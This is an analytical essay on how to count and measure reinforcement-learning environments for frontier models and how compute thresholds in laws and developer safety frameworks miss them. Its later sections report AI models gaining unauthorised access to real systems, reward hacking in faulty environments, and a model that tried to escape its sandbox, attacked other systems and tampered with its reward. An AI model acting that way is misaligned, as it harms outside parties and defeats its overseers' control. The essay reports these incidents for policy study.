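The reported number of environments for GLM-5 is almost 500 times that for Nemotron 3 Super, but the first counts individual software issues and the second counts whole families of tasks. NVIDIA uses the word "environment" this way because of its training software, which *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes as a set of servers, each able to supply any number of problems. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super on software engineering in a separate stage, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), so the count of 21 environments may be incomplete. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists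 about fifteen areas of work, from office tasks to safety, instead of giving a count.

DeepSeek's sandbox count, which is in the millions, measures how many attempts it can run at the same time. It doesn't measure how many different environments DeepSeek has, because a developer could run a million copies of one environment.

The meaning of "environment" also changes within a single report. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks in a Jupyter notebook (a tool for running code step by step) and 4,417 general tasks in the 1,827 synthetic applications. The number of environments depends on whether each task counts as one or whether tasks that share an application or tool count together.

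| Counting rule | Environments |
|---|---|
| One for each kind of agent work | 4 |
| One for each synthetic application, plus one each for coding, search and the notebook | 1,830 |
| The same, but with a separate environment for each coding task | 26,496 |
| One for each task | 85,267 |

Each rule matches an existing usage. The first is close to the one behind NVIDIA's figure, and the third follows DeepSeek's wording. The last follows the common industry habit of calling one container with one task an environment. For the same training data, the highest count is more than 21,000 times the lowest.

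Z.ai's figures have a similar problem. In one passage of its report, the 10,000 environments come from software issues alone, while in another, 10,000 "training scenarios" cover both software issues and terminal tasks. The report also treats the slide-making setting as a single environment, however many slide decks the model produced there.

Researchers who work on older forms of RL have the same difficulty. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) lists public code libraries with the number of environments in each. Lanro-gym is listed with 4,781, a library of masked Atari games with 955, and many others with one. Adding lanro-gym to a collection would raise the total more than adding 4,000 single-environment libraries.

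The harness that connects a model to its tools also complicates counting. DeepSeek scaled up its latest RL by adding harnesses as well as compute, and NVIDIA varied harnesses so that the model wouldn't depend on one design. A new harness can change the actions available to the model, which creates a new environment by Zhang and colleagues' definition, even if the repository and the bug stay the same. Most published counts don't include harness changes, but Alibaba's count for Qwen3.7 probably does.

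Portfolio B's 100-to-1 lead therefore depends on what its thousand environments are. If they are code repositories that the model works on through the same command line, and Portfolio A's ten are unrelated programs, a strict count might put A ahead.

### Number of tasks

Tasks are easier to define, and a supplier's invoice usually lists them. But a published total depends on how the developer filtered the tasks. For its synthetic applications, DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. For mathematics and science, Z.ai concentrated on problems that stronger models could solve but its previous model solved rarely or never. Xiaomi's 90,000 coding tasks are 3.6 times DeepSeek's 24,667, but the ratio means little unless both companies filtered their tasks the same way.

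The total number of tasks is meaningless when programs generate the problems. Each of the 400 environments that Zeng and colleagues wrote can produce unlimited problems, so their sorting environment alone has infinitely many tasks. Counting only the problems the model attempted gives a finite number, but this mostly reflects how much the model was trained, which FLOP already measures.

A better count would include only tasks that can teach the model something. Suppose the model already solves most of Portfolio A's short tasks every time, so that only 8% have a useful pass rate, compared with 90% of B's. A then has 8,000 useful tasks and B has 9,000, so A no longer leads. Measuring these pass rates with eight attempts per task would take 800,000 rollouts for A alone, and only someone with access to the model could run them.

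The result also goes out of date, because attempts by a stronger model can expose faults that earlier attempts did not. DeepSeek therefore checks its tasks again whenever it uses them in a new run.

### Human task-time

Barnett and colleagues measure tasks by how long a person would need to do them, which distinguishes a 15-minute job from a four-hour one. A supplier can measure this time by timing the people who solve its tasks. Anyone else has to guess, and the guess strongly affects the total.

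DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks show how much. DeepSeek doesn't give times for them, so suppose that a coding task takes a person one hour and every other task takes 15 minutes:

24,667 × 1 hour + 60,600 × 0.25 hours ≈ 39,800 hours ≈ 4.5 years

If a coding task takes four hours instead, the total is about 113,800 hours, or 13 years of round-the-clock work, the unit Barnett and colleagues use in their estimates. The threefold difference comes from changing only the assumed time per coding task, though coding tasks are less than a third of all tasks.

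Even accurate task times can mislead, because some work is slow for people but easy for a model. Copying 500 records between spreadsheets by hand might take someone four hours. A model can write a short program to do it in a minute, and would learn little from doing it again. Portfolio B could consist entirely of such work and still have 1.6 times as much task-time as A.

Task-time is more useful for planning compute. Longer tasks usually need longer rollouts, so a developer that knows the task-time of its collection can estimate how many FLOP it can use on the collection before the model has to repeat tasks many times.

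### Money

Auditors can check spending on environments against invoices, and dollars allow comparison between buyers. Spending also shows how much a laboratory expects to gain from the environments, at least where it can freely buy what it wants. But the total includes things that don't affect training, such as the large premium for exclusive rights.

The main weakness of spending as a measure appears when software replaces people in writing tasks. A generator that produced good tasks for $10 each could write 10,000 of them for $100,000. If those tasks were as good as Portfolio B's, a forecaster tracking spending would see it fall 99.5% with no loss of training material.

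The price of training data doesn't always reflect its value. Zeng and colleagues found that their 400 environments outperformed DeepMath-103K, a mathematics collection that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. They call their approach far more cost-efficient, but they don't put a price on their own work, which they describe as substantial human effort. A company would record that work as salaries, not as spending on data.

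### Whether an agent could tell two environments apart

Money and counts can't show whether a collection repeats itself. Zhang and colleagues turn their test for whether two environments count as the same into a behavioural distance between E and E′:

d(E, E′; H, Π) = the largest value, over all policies π in Π, of D(P(z₁ … z_H | π, E), P(z₁ … z_H | π, E′))

Each z is a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what signal came back in one step. H is the number of steps. Π is a set of probing policies, which are different ways an agent might explore. P gives the probability of each possible sequence of records, and D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the distance is zero, no policy in Π can distinguish the environments within H steps.

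Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of D open. One common choice is total variation distance, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two environments have no possible outcomes in common. For example, one copy of a shop might confirm every order immediately, while another asks for an email confirmation on a random 10% of orders. A probe that only browses gives a distance of 0, and a probe that places one order gives 0.1. After ten orders, the chance that the second shop has asked for at least one confirmation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so the distance is about 0.65. The measured distance therefore depends on how long the probes run and whether any of them places an order.

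Computing this requires working copies of both environments and a set of agents to explore them, but not the developer's model, so an auditor with access to the collection could do it. The result is only a lower bound because the auditor could never try every policy. Any difference the agents find is real, but poorly chosen agents may find none even where one exists.

Behavioural distance is also sensitive to trivial differences. If the agent can see colours, a shop with blue buttons is at a distance of 1 from an otherwise identical shop with green buttons, the same distance as between a shop and a spreadsheet. It can therefore identify exact duplicates, but it can't rank collections by variety unless someone first decides which differences matter.

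Zhang and colleagues also suggest publishing simpler statistics with any collection, such as the share of environments that run without crashing, whether scores stay the same on repeated trials, the length of the shortest solution and the cost of each valid environment. They rightly treat lines of code as only a rough indication of engineering effort. They give AutoEnv's games an average of 973 lines, while the paper that introduced AutoEnv gave about 470. The longest programs in their comparison, at about 4,560 lines, belong to a web simulator that gives the agent no reward.

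### Which skills a collection covers

Zhu and colleagues measure variety by the skills that environments require. They collected 40 attempts at each of their 200 picture environments, half by the small model they wanted to train and half by a stronger one, Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 then divided each attempt into skills such as "identifying the target position", and the researchers checked its output and removed labels that were too vague. After merging skills that meant the same thing, they had 72 core skills and a skill profile for every environment.

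To choose a training set, they start with an empty set S and repeatedly add the environment e with the highest gain:

new coverage = total weight of the skills that e requires and S lacks

redundancy = highest similarity between the profile of e and any profile in S

conflict = highest value of max(0, −cos(g_e, g_e′)) for any e′ in S

gain = λ₁ × new coverage − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

Here g is the gradient. The formula ignores positive cosines, so only opposing gradients count as conflict. The researchers choose the values of the three λ. Core skills carry more weight than skills that appear only occasionally.

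In an invented example, every λ is 1, core skills have a weight of 1 and other skills have a weight of 0.5. A maze adds two new core skills and one minor skill. Its closest match in S has a similarity of 0.3, and its worst cosine is −0.2, so its gain is 2.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.0. A second card game adds one core skill, has a similarity of 0.9 to a game already in S and has no negative cosines. Its gain is 1 − 0.9 − 0 = 0.1, so the maze is added first.

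This score has better evidence than the other measures of variety, because the 30 environments it selected trained a better model than all 170 did at equal compute. It also requires the most access. Measuring coverage and redundancy requires the environments, 8,000 recorded attempts for a pool of 200, and a strong model to label them. Measuring conflict requires the weights of the model in training and the ability to compute its gradients, so only the developer can do it for a closed model. Gradients change as the model learns, so the developer may have to measure conflict again later in the run.

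Coverage stops being informative once a collection includes every skill on the list. The chosen 30 environments and the original 200 both cover all 72 core skills, so both score 100%. The list came from those 200 environments, so full coverage means only that none of the core skills found in that pool is missing. Two companies that made their own lists couldn't compare percentages, because one annotator might record "reading a grid" as one skill and another might record it as four.

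### Compute-equivalent gain

All these measures describe the collection. Compute-equivalent gain describes what it achieves, in units that a compute forecast can use. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance p.
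2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and measure its performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They applied this to published results. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the pre-training. Most of the techniques they studied gave gains above 5.

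The gain can vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, but the lower bound on two broader science tests was 6. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute usually helps with a wider range of tasks. Measuring the gain from environments would be most informative on tests that differ from the training tasks.

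Compute-equivalent gain can fail as a measure, as Zeng and colleagues' saturated model shows. The model gained 3.37 points from 1,100 GPU hours in the new environments and 0.49 points from 3,600 more hours on the old problems. Calculating its compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how many hours on the old problems would have produced 3.37 points. Nobody ran that experiment, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how the old training would have continued. The model had already used more than 20,000 hours of RL, which the last column includes.

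| Assumption about more training on the old problems | Extra hours needed for +3.37 | Gain, counting added hours only | Gain, counting all RL hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra hour adds as much as in the 3,600-hour run | 24,800 | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| Each doubling of total hours adds the same amount | 42,400 | 39 | 3.0 |
| Scores level off before reaching +3.37 | No number is enough | No finite value | No finite value |

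The first two rows differ by a factor of 10 or more, depending on whether C includes the earlier RL. The third row is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues chose this model because it had stopped improving. If no amount of extra compute can match the gain, C′ doesn't exist and the ratio has no value. The 3,600-hour run makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because scores were still rising slightly.

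The measure can mislead even before that point. Take the invented model from earlier, in which output is the harmonic mean of compute and environments, starting from four units of compute and one of environments. Adding 10% more environments raises output as much as multiplying compute by 1.6, and adding 25% more is equivalent to multiplying compute by five. With a third more environments, output reaches a level that compute alone can only approach, so the measured gain is infinite. Yet output rises smoothly, from 1.6 to about 1.7, 1.9 and 2.0. A developer could therefore report a fivefold gain one year and an infinite gain the next after two similar improvements.

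The value also depends on how the extra compute is used. Davidson and colleagues assume it is used for more pre-training, whereas Zeng and colleagues' comparison uses it for more RL on the same problems. A model with more pre-training would probably score higher on the same six tests, so a finite amount of pre-training compute could match the gain even if no amount of RL compute on the same problems could. Developers would avoid most of these problems by reporting the difference in scores at equal compute, along with the amount of compute.

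### An experiment a developer could run

Comparing models trained on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments at equal compute, as described earlier, would measure that difference directly. A developer with 1,200 environments could hold out 200 for testing and draw the three training sets from the rest.

Withholding whole families of environments, such as every shopping site, would be a stricter test than withholding environments at random, as Zeng and colleagues did. Skill profiles like those of Zhu and colleagues could help identify the families.

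To keep compute equal, the developer should count every token the model generates, including those in discarded attempts, because equal numbers of steps don't guarantee equal FLOP.

To measure the effect of the number of environments, an experiment needs several random selections of each size, because one set of ten may happen to suit the tests. Task difficulty also needs to be adjusted to the model in every run. Otherwise, a larger set could do worse only because more of its tasks are too hard.

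**Varying compute as well.** A small run may be unable to use a thousand environments, so the developer should repeat the comparison at several budgets. The results might look like these invented scores on the withheld environments:

| Training environments | 1 unit of compute | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 27 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 28 | 37 |

The number of environments makes no useful difference with one unit of compute. With 16 units, the model trained on a thousand environments scores 12 points more than the one trained on ten. A model trained on a hundred environments reaches 27 with four units, and one trained on ten doesn't reach 27 even with 16, so the compute-equivalent gain from using a hundred environments instead of ten is more than fourfold. If all three rows were the same, a forecast based on FLOP could ignore the number of environments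 without losing accuracy.

If one unit were 0.1% of the compute planned for the full RL run, the nine runs would use 6.3% of that compute, and running each with three random selections would use about 19%. That is a lot for one question, but developers already use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. They could start with the two smaller budgets, which would use about 4.5% for all three selections.

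Public benchmarks can't replace the withheld environments, because developers may have trained on environments modelled on those benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a finance environment that NVIDIA built to improve the abilities measured by a public test called Finance Agent. The model trains there with the same tools for searching company filings and retrieving evidence that NVIDIA uses in its evaluation. The withheld environments have to stay out of every stage of training, including any examples the model learns to imitate, and the developer needs a fresh set once it starts using the results to decide what to train on next.

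## What laws and developers' safety frameworks count

Three laws use compute to single out the most advanced AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. None requires a developer to run the experiment just described or to report how many environments it used to train a model.

### Compute thresholds in law

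The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole European market. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) explain how the Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that these models have systemic risk, though their providers can contest this, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

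PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission requires providers to count the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work that improves the model. RL changes the model's weights, so it counts. It is less clear whether synthetic data includes environments written by a model, but the answer hardly affects the total. Writing 200,000 tasks at three million tokens each would take a model of DeepSeek's size about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of the threshold.

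Pre-training and RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero together took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and RL was only a sixth of that. DeepSeek could have done more than eleven times as much RL, in any number of environments, and stayed under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it needs to document only the changes and the new training data. If another company had taken DeepSeek's pre-trained model and repeated the R1-Zero training, it would have used a fifth of the original compute and would not have taken on those duties, although that training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition to 71%.

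Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission keeps compute as the best approach for now, but it can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set. A large collection of environments might count as a large data set, but someone would first have to decide what to count.

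Under the EU AI Act, providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025). Such a summary suits text and images better than software that generates new problems during training. For example, Zeng and colleagues' sorting environment contains no fixed content to summarise.

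The American laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and explicitly include RL. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's definition covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's lawmakers took this definition almost word for word from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definition does not mention computation used to generate data, so it may be narrower than the European rule.

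An earlier version of the RAISE Act applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. Lawmakers removed that condition in the amendment that New York's governor signed in March 2026. The condition covered only spending on compute, so it would not have counted money paid to people who write tasks for reinforcement-learning environments.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 requires developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers with less revenue must publish a simpler report. Neither state requires developers to report on their training environments.

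Each of these thresholds only separates the models above it from those below, so a developer's next model can be far more capable without crossing one. Barnett and colleagues put the pre-training compute of a leading model in mid-2025 at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the American threshold. For the largest developers, a hundredfold increase in environments would make no legal difference. But a developer just below the threshold might match a covered model's capability by training on better environments and remain outside both state laws.

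### When developers test a model again

Developers' safety frameworks determine when a company must reassess a model's dangers. Early frameworks relied on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

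Anthropic used a similar pair of triggers from October 2024 until February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic defined effective compute much as Davidson and colleagues define compute-equivalent gain, so better environments could in principle increase it.

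In practice, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, before any training in RL environments. For later improvements it counted calendar time, because it said it had no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. Suppose a laboratory with this policy completed an assessment in January. In February it took the same pre-trained model and trained it on a hundred times as many environments, using the same amount of RL compute as before. The compute trigger would not have required a new assessment, because pre-training had not changed. The calendar trigger would have required one in July, as it would have if the laboratory had made only minor adjustments. Only the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could have ordered an earlier assessment.

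Anthropic's original interval was three months instead of six. It lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to test thoroughly, and it acknowledged that one round had finished three days late. The longer interval also allows more progress between tests. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for horizons at 80% reliability, they grow 1.6-fold in three months and 2.7-fold in six.

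Anthropic dropped both triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 8, contains no multiple of compute that sets off an assessment. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
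- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour) or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

These triggers depend on the model's abilities and risks, so a large gain from environments would qualify just as a gain from compute would. But Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", and it can judge a model's abilities only after training and testing it. The compute trigger was cruder, but staff could use it during pre-training to see that an assessment was due.

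Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute in one place, the threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to run at twice its previous fastest sustained rate, if automated research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold gain over the same period. Such an acceleration would presumably count towards the threshold if it came from environments that models built, but probably not if newly hired people wrote them, because Anthropic excludes gains from extra staff.

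OpenAI has also moved away from compute multiples. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Compute still helps define which models are covered by OpenAI's rules for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adopts the definitions in California's law and the AI Act.

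The table applies each rule to the laboratory in the example, with a new model finished in March, two months after the last assessment.

| Rule | What sets it off | Would it register the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No, unless the Commission designates the model for other reasons |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL | No |
| OpenAI's first framework | Effective training compute doubles | Only if the measure includes gains from RL |
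| Google DeepMind's first framework | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | In April, by the calendar |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | In July, by the calendar |
| Anthropic now | A significantly more capable or riskier model, plus regular reports | Yes, if Anthropic judges the gain significant |
| OpenAI now | Each move to a new stage of use | Yes, as for any new model |

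### Environments that developers treat as risky

Developers already sort environments by risk, though their safety frameworks don't count them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) describes the changes that followed. Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on unreleased models and built a classifier to monitor the model inside them. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others needed a newer classifier.

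The same post contains the fullest account by any large American developer of problems in its own environments. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, wrote a specification that every environment and reward must follow, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Some had stayed in training because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

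Anthropic did not publish the total number of environments. If it had 10,000, more than 1,000 were faulty, and a simple count would have included them.

Faulty environments can also change what a model tends to do. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on only 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its isolated computer, attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did any of this to the same degree. Anthropic did not report a comparison with a model trained for equally long on sound environments, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the flaws and how much from the extra training.

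OpenAI sorted its training runs mainly by what the model could do in them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It now requires the strictest security for its Astra models and for any work related to cybersecurity.

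*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes practices OpenAI published on September 29 for making a safety case before RL training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people review the training data for flaws, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. It also recommends tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, and the practices cover only RL training.

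These controls could affect the variety of environments as well as their safety. According to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed RL on its most advanced models on October 1 and barred them from the internet during training. An environment that used live websites now needs copies or stored pages. A developer under such a rule may have to buy or generate more simulated software to keep the same variety.

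### The case for reporting environments

Laws could require developers to report on their environments, publicly or in confidence. The main benefit would be early warning, because a developer knows most of its environment collection before a large run begins, just as it knows its compute budget. The AI Act already uses compute for early warning. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or they expect it to. They must include their estimate and explain how they made it. In a similar notice, a developer could report that its next model will train on ten times as many environments as its last one.

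The kinds of environment may be more informative than the number. Suppose a developer adds 3,000 environments that simulate the control software of power stations, while its safety tests for hacking cover only websites. An inspector who saw a list of the environments would know to ask for a test on industrial systems before the training run ended, but a FLOP estimate would not reveal the need for one.

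A capable model can also attack real systems during training, before any release testing, which is why OpenAI now monitors training runs and tests smaller models before a large run. A description of the environments, including which ones allow code execution or network access, would help an outside reviewer judge that risk. Developers that review every environment internally already have much of this information.

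### The case against

Developers have no agreed unit for reporting environments. The training data for DeepSeek-V3.2 contains anywhere from four to 85,267 environments, depending on the counting rule. Regulators could avoid comparing developers by asking each one to report changes from one model to the next under its own fixed rule. But developers keep inventing new kinds of environment, and a fixed rule may soon fit them badly.

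Developers would also have an incentive to manipulate any unit that regulators cared about. Xiang and colleagues chained a few hundred puzzles into tens of thousands of combinations, and a developer could do the same to look advanced. A developer could also report all its coding tasks as a single environment to avoid scrutiny. Compute is harder to disguise because chips and electricity leave records outside the training team.

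Developers regard environments as trade secrets. Some pay four or five times the normal price to keep a task away from competitors, and a public list would reveal what they are trying to teach their next model. Confidential reporting would largely solve this problem. Anthropic's current policy allows it to remove details of its training methods from public Risk Reports but lets outside reviewers see nearly complete versions. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers models that cross its automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

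Critics can also argue that capability tests make the reports unnecessary. A test measures what a model can do, whether the ability came from compute, text or environments. The number of environments predicts ability poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 170 environments did no better than one trained on 30 chosen at random with equal compute. A regulator who treated a fivefold increase as a warning would sometimes delay a model that had hardly improved.

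The reply is that tests find only what their designers look for. Anthropic had tested its models before the July incidents, but wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The incidents concerned willingness to cause harm rather than a hidden skill, but an untested skill could go unnoticed in the same way.

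However, the incident doesn't show that a report would have helped. Anthropic had full access to its environments and had already found and repaired many faulty ones, but still did not foresee the problem. A list of environments is most useful for skills that the developer trained directly but neglected to test. It is less useful for skills that appear by transfer. In Xi and colleagues' study, for example, training on question answering improved a model's online shopping, which few people reading the list would have thought to test.
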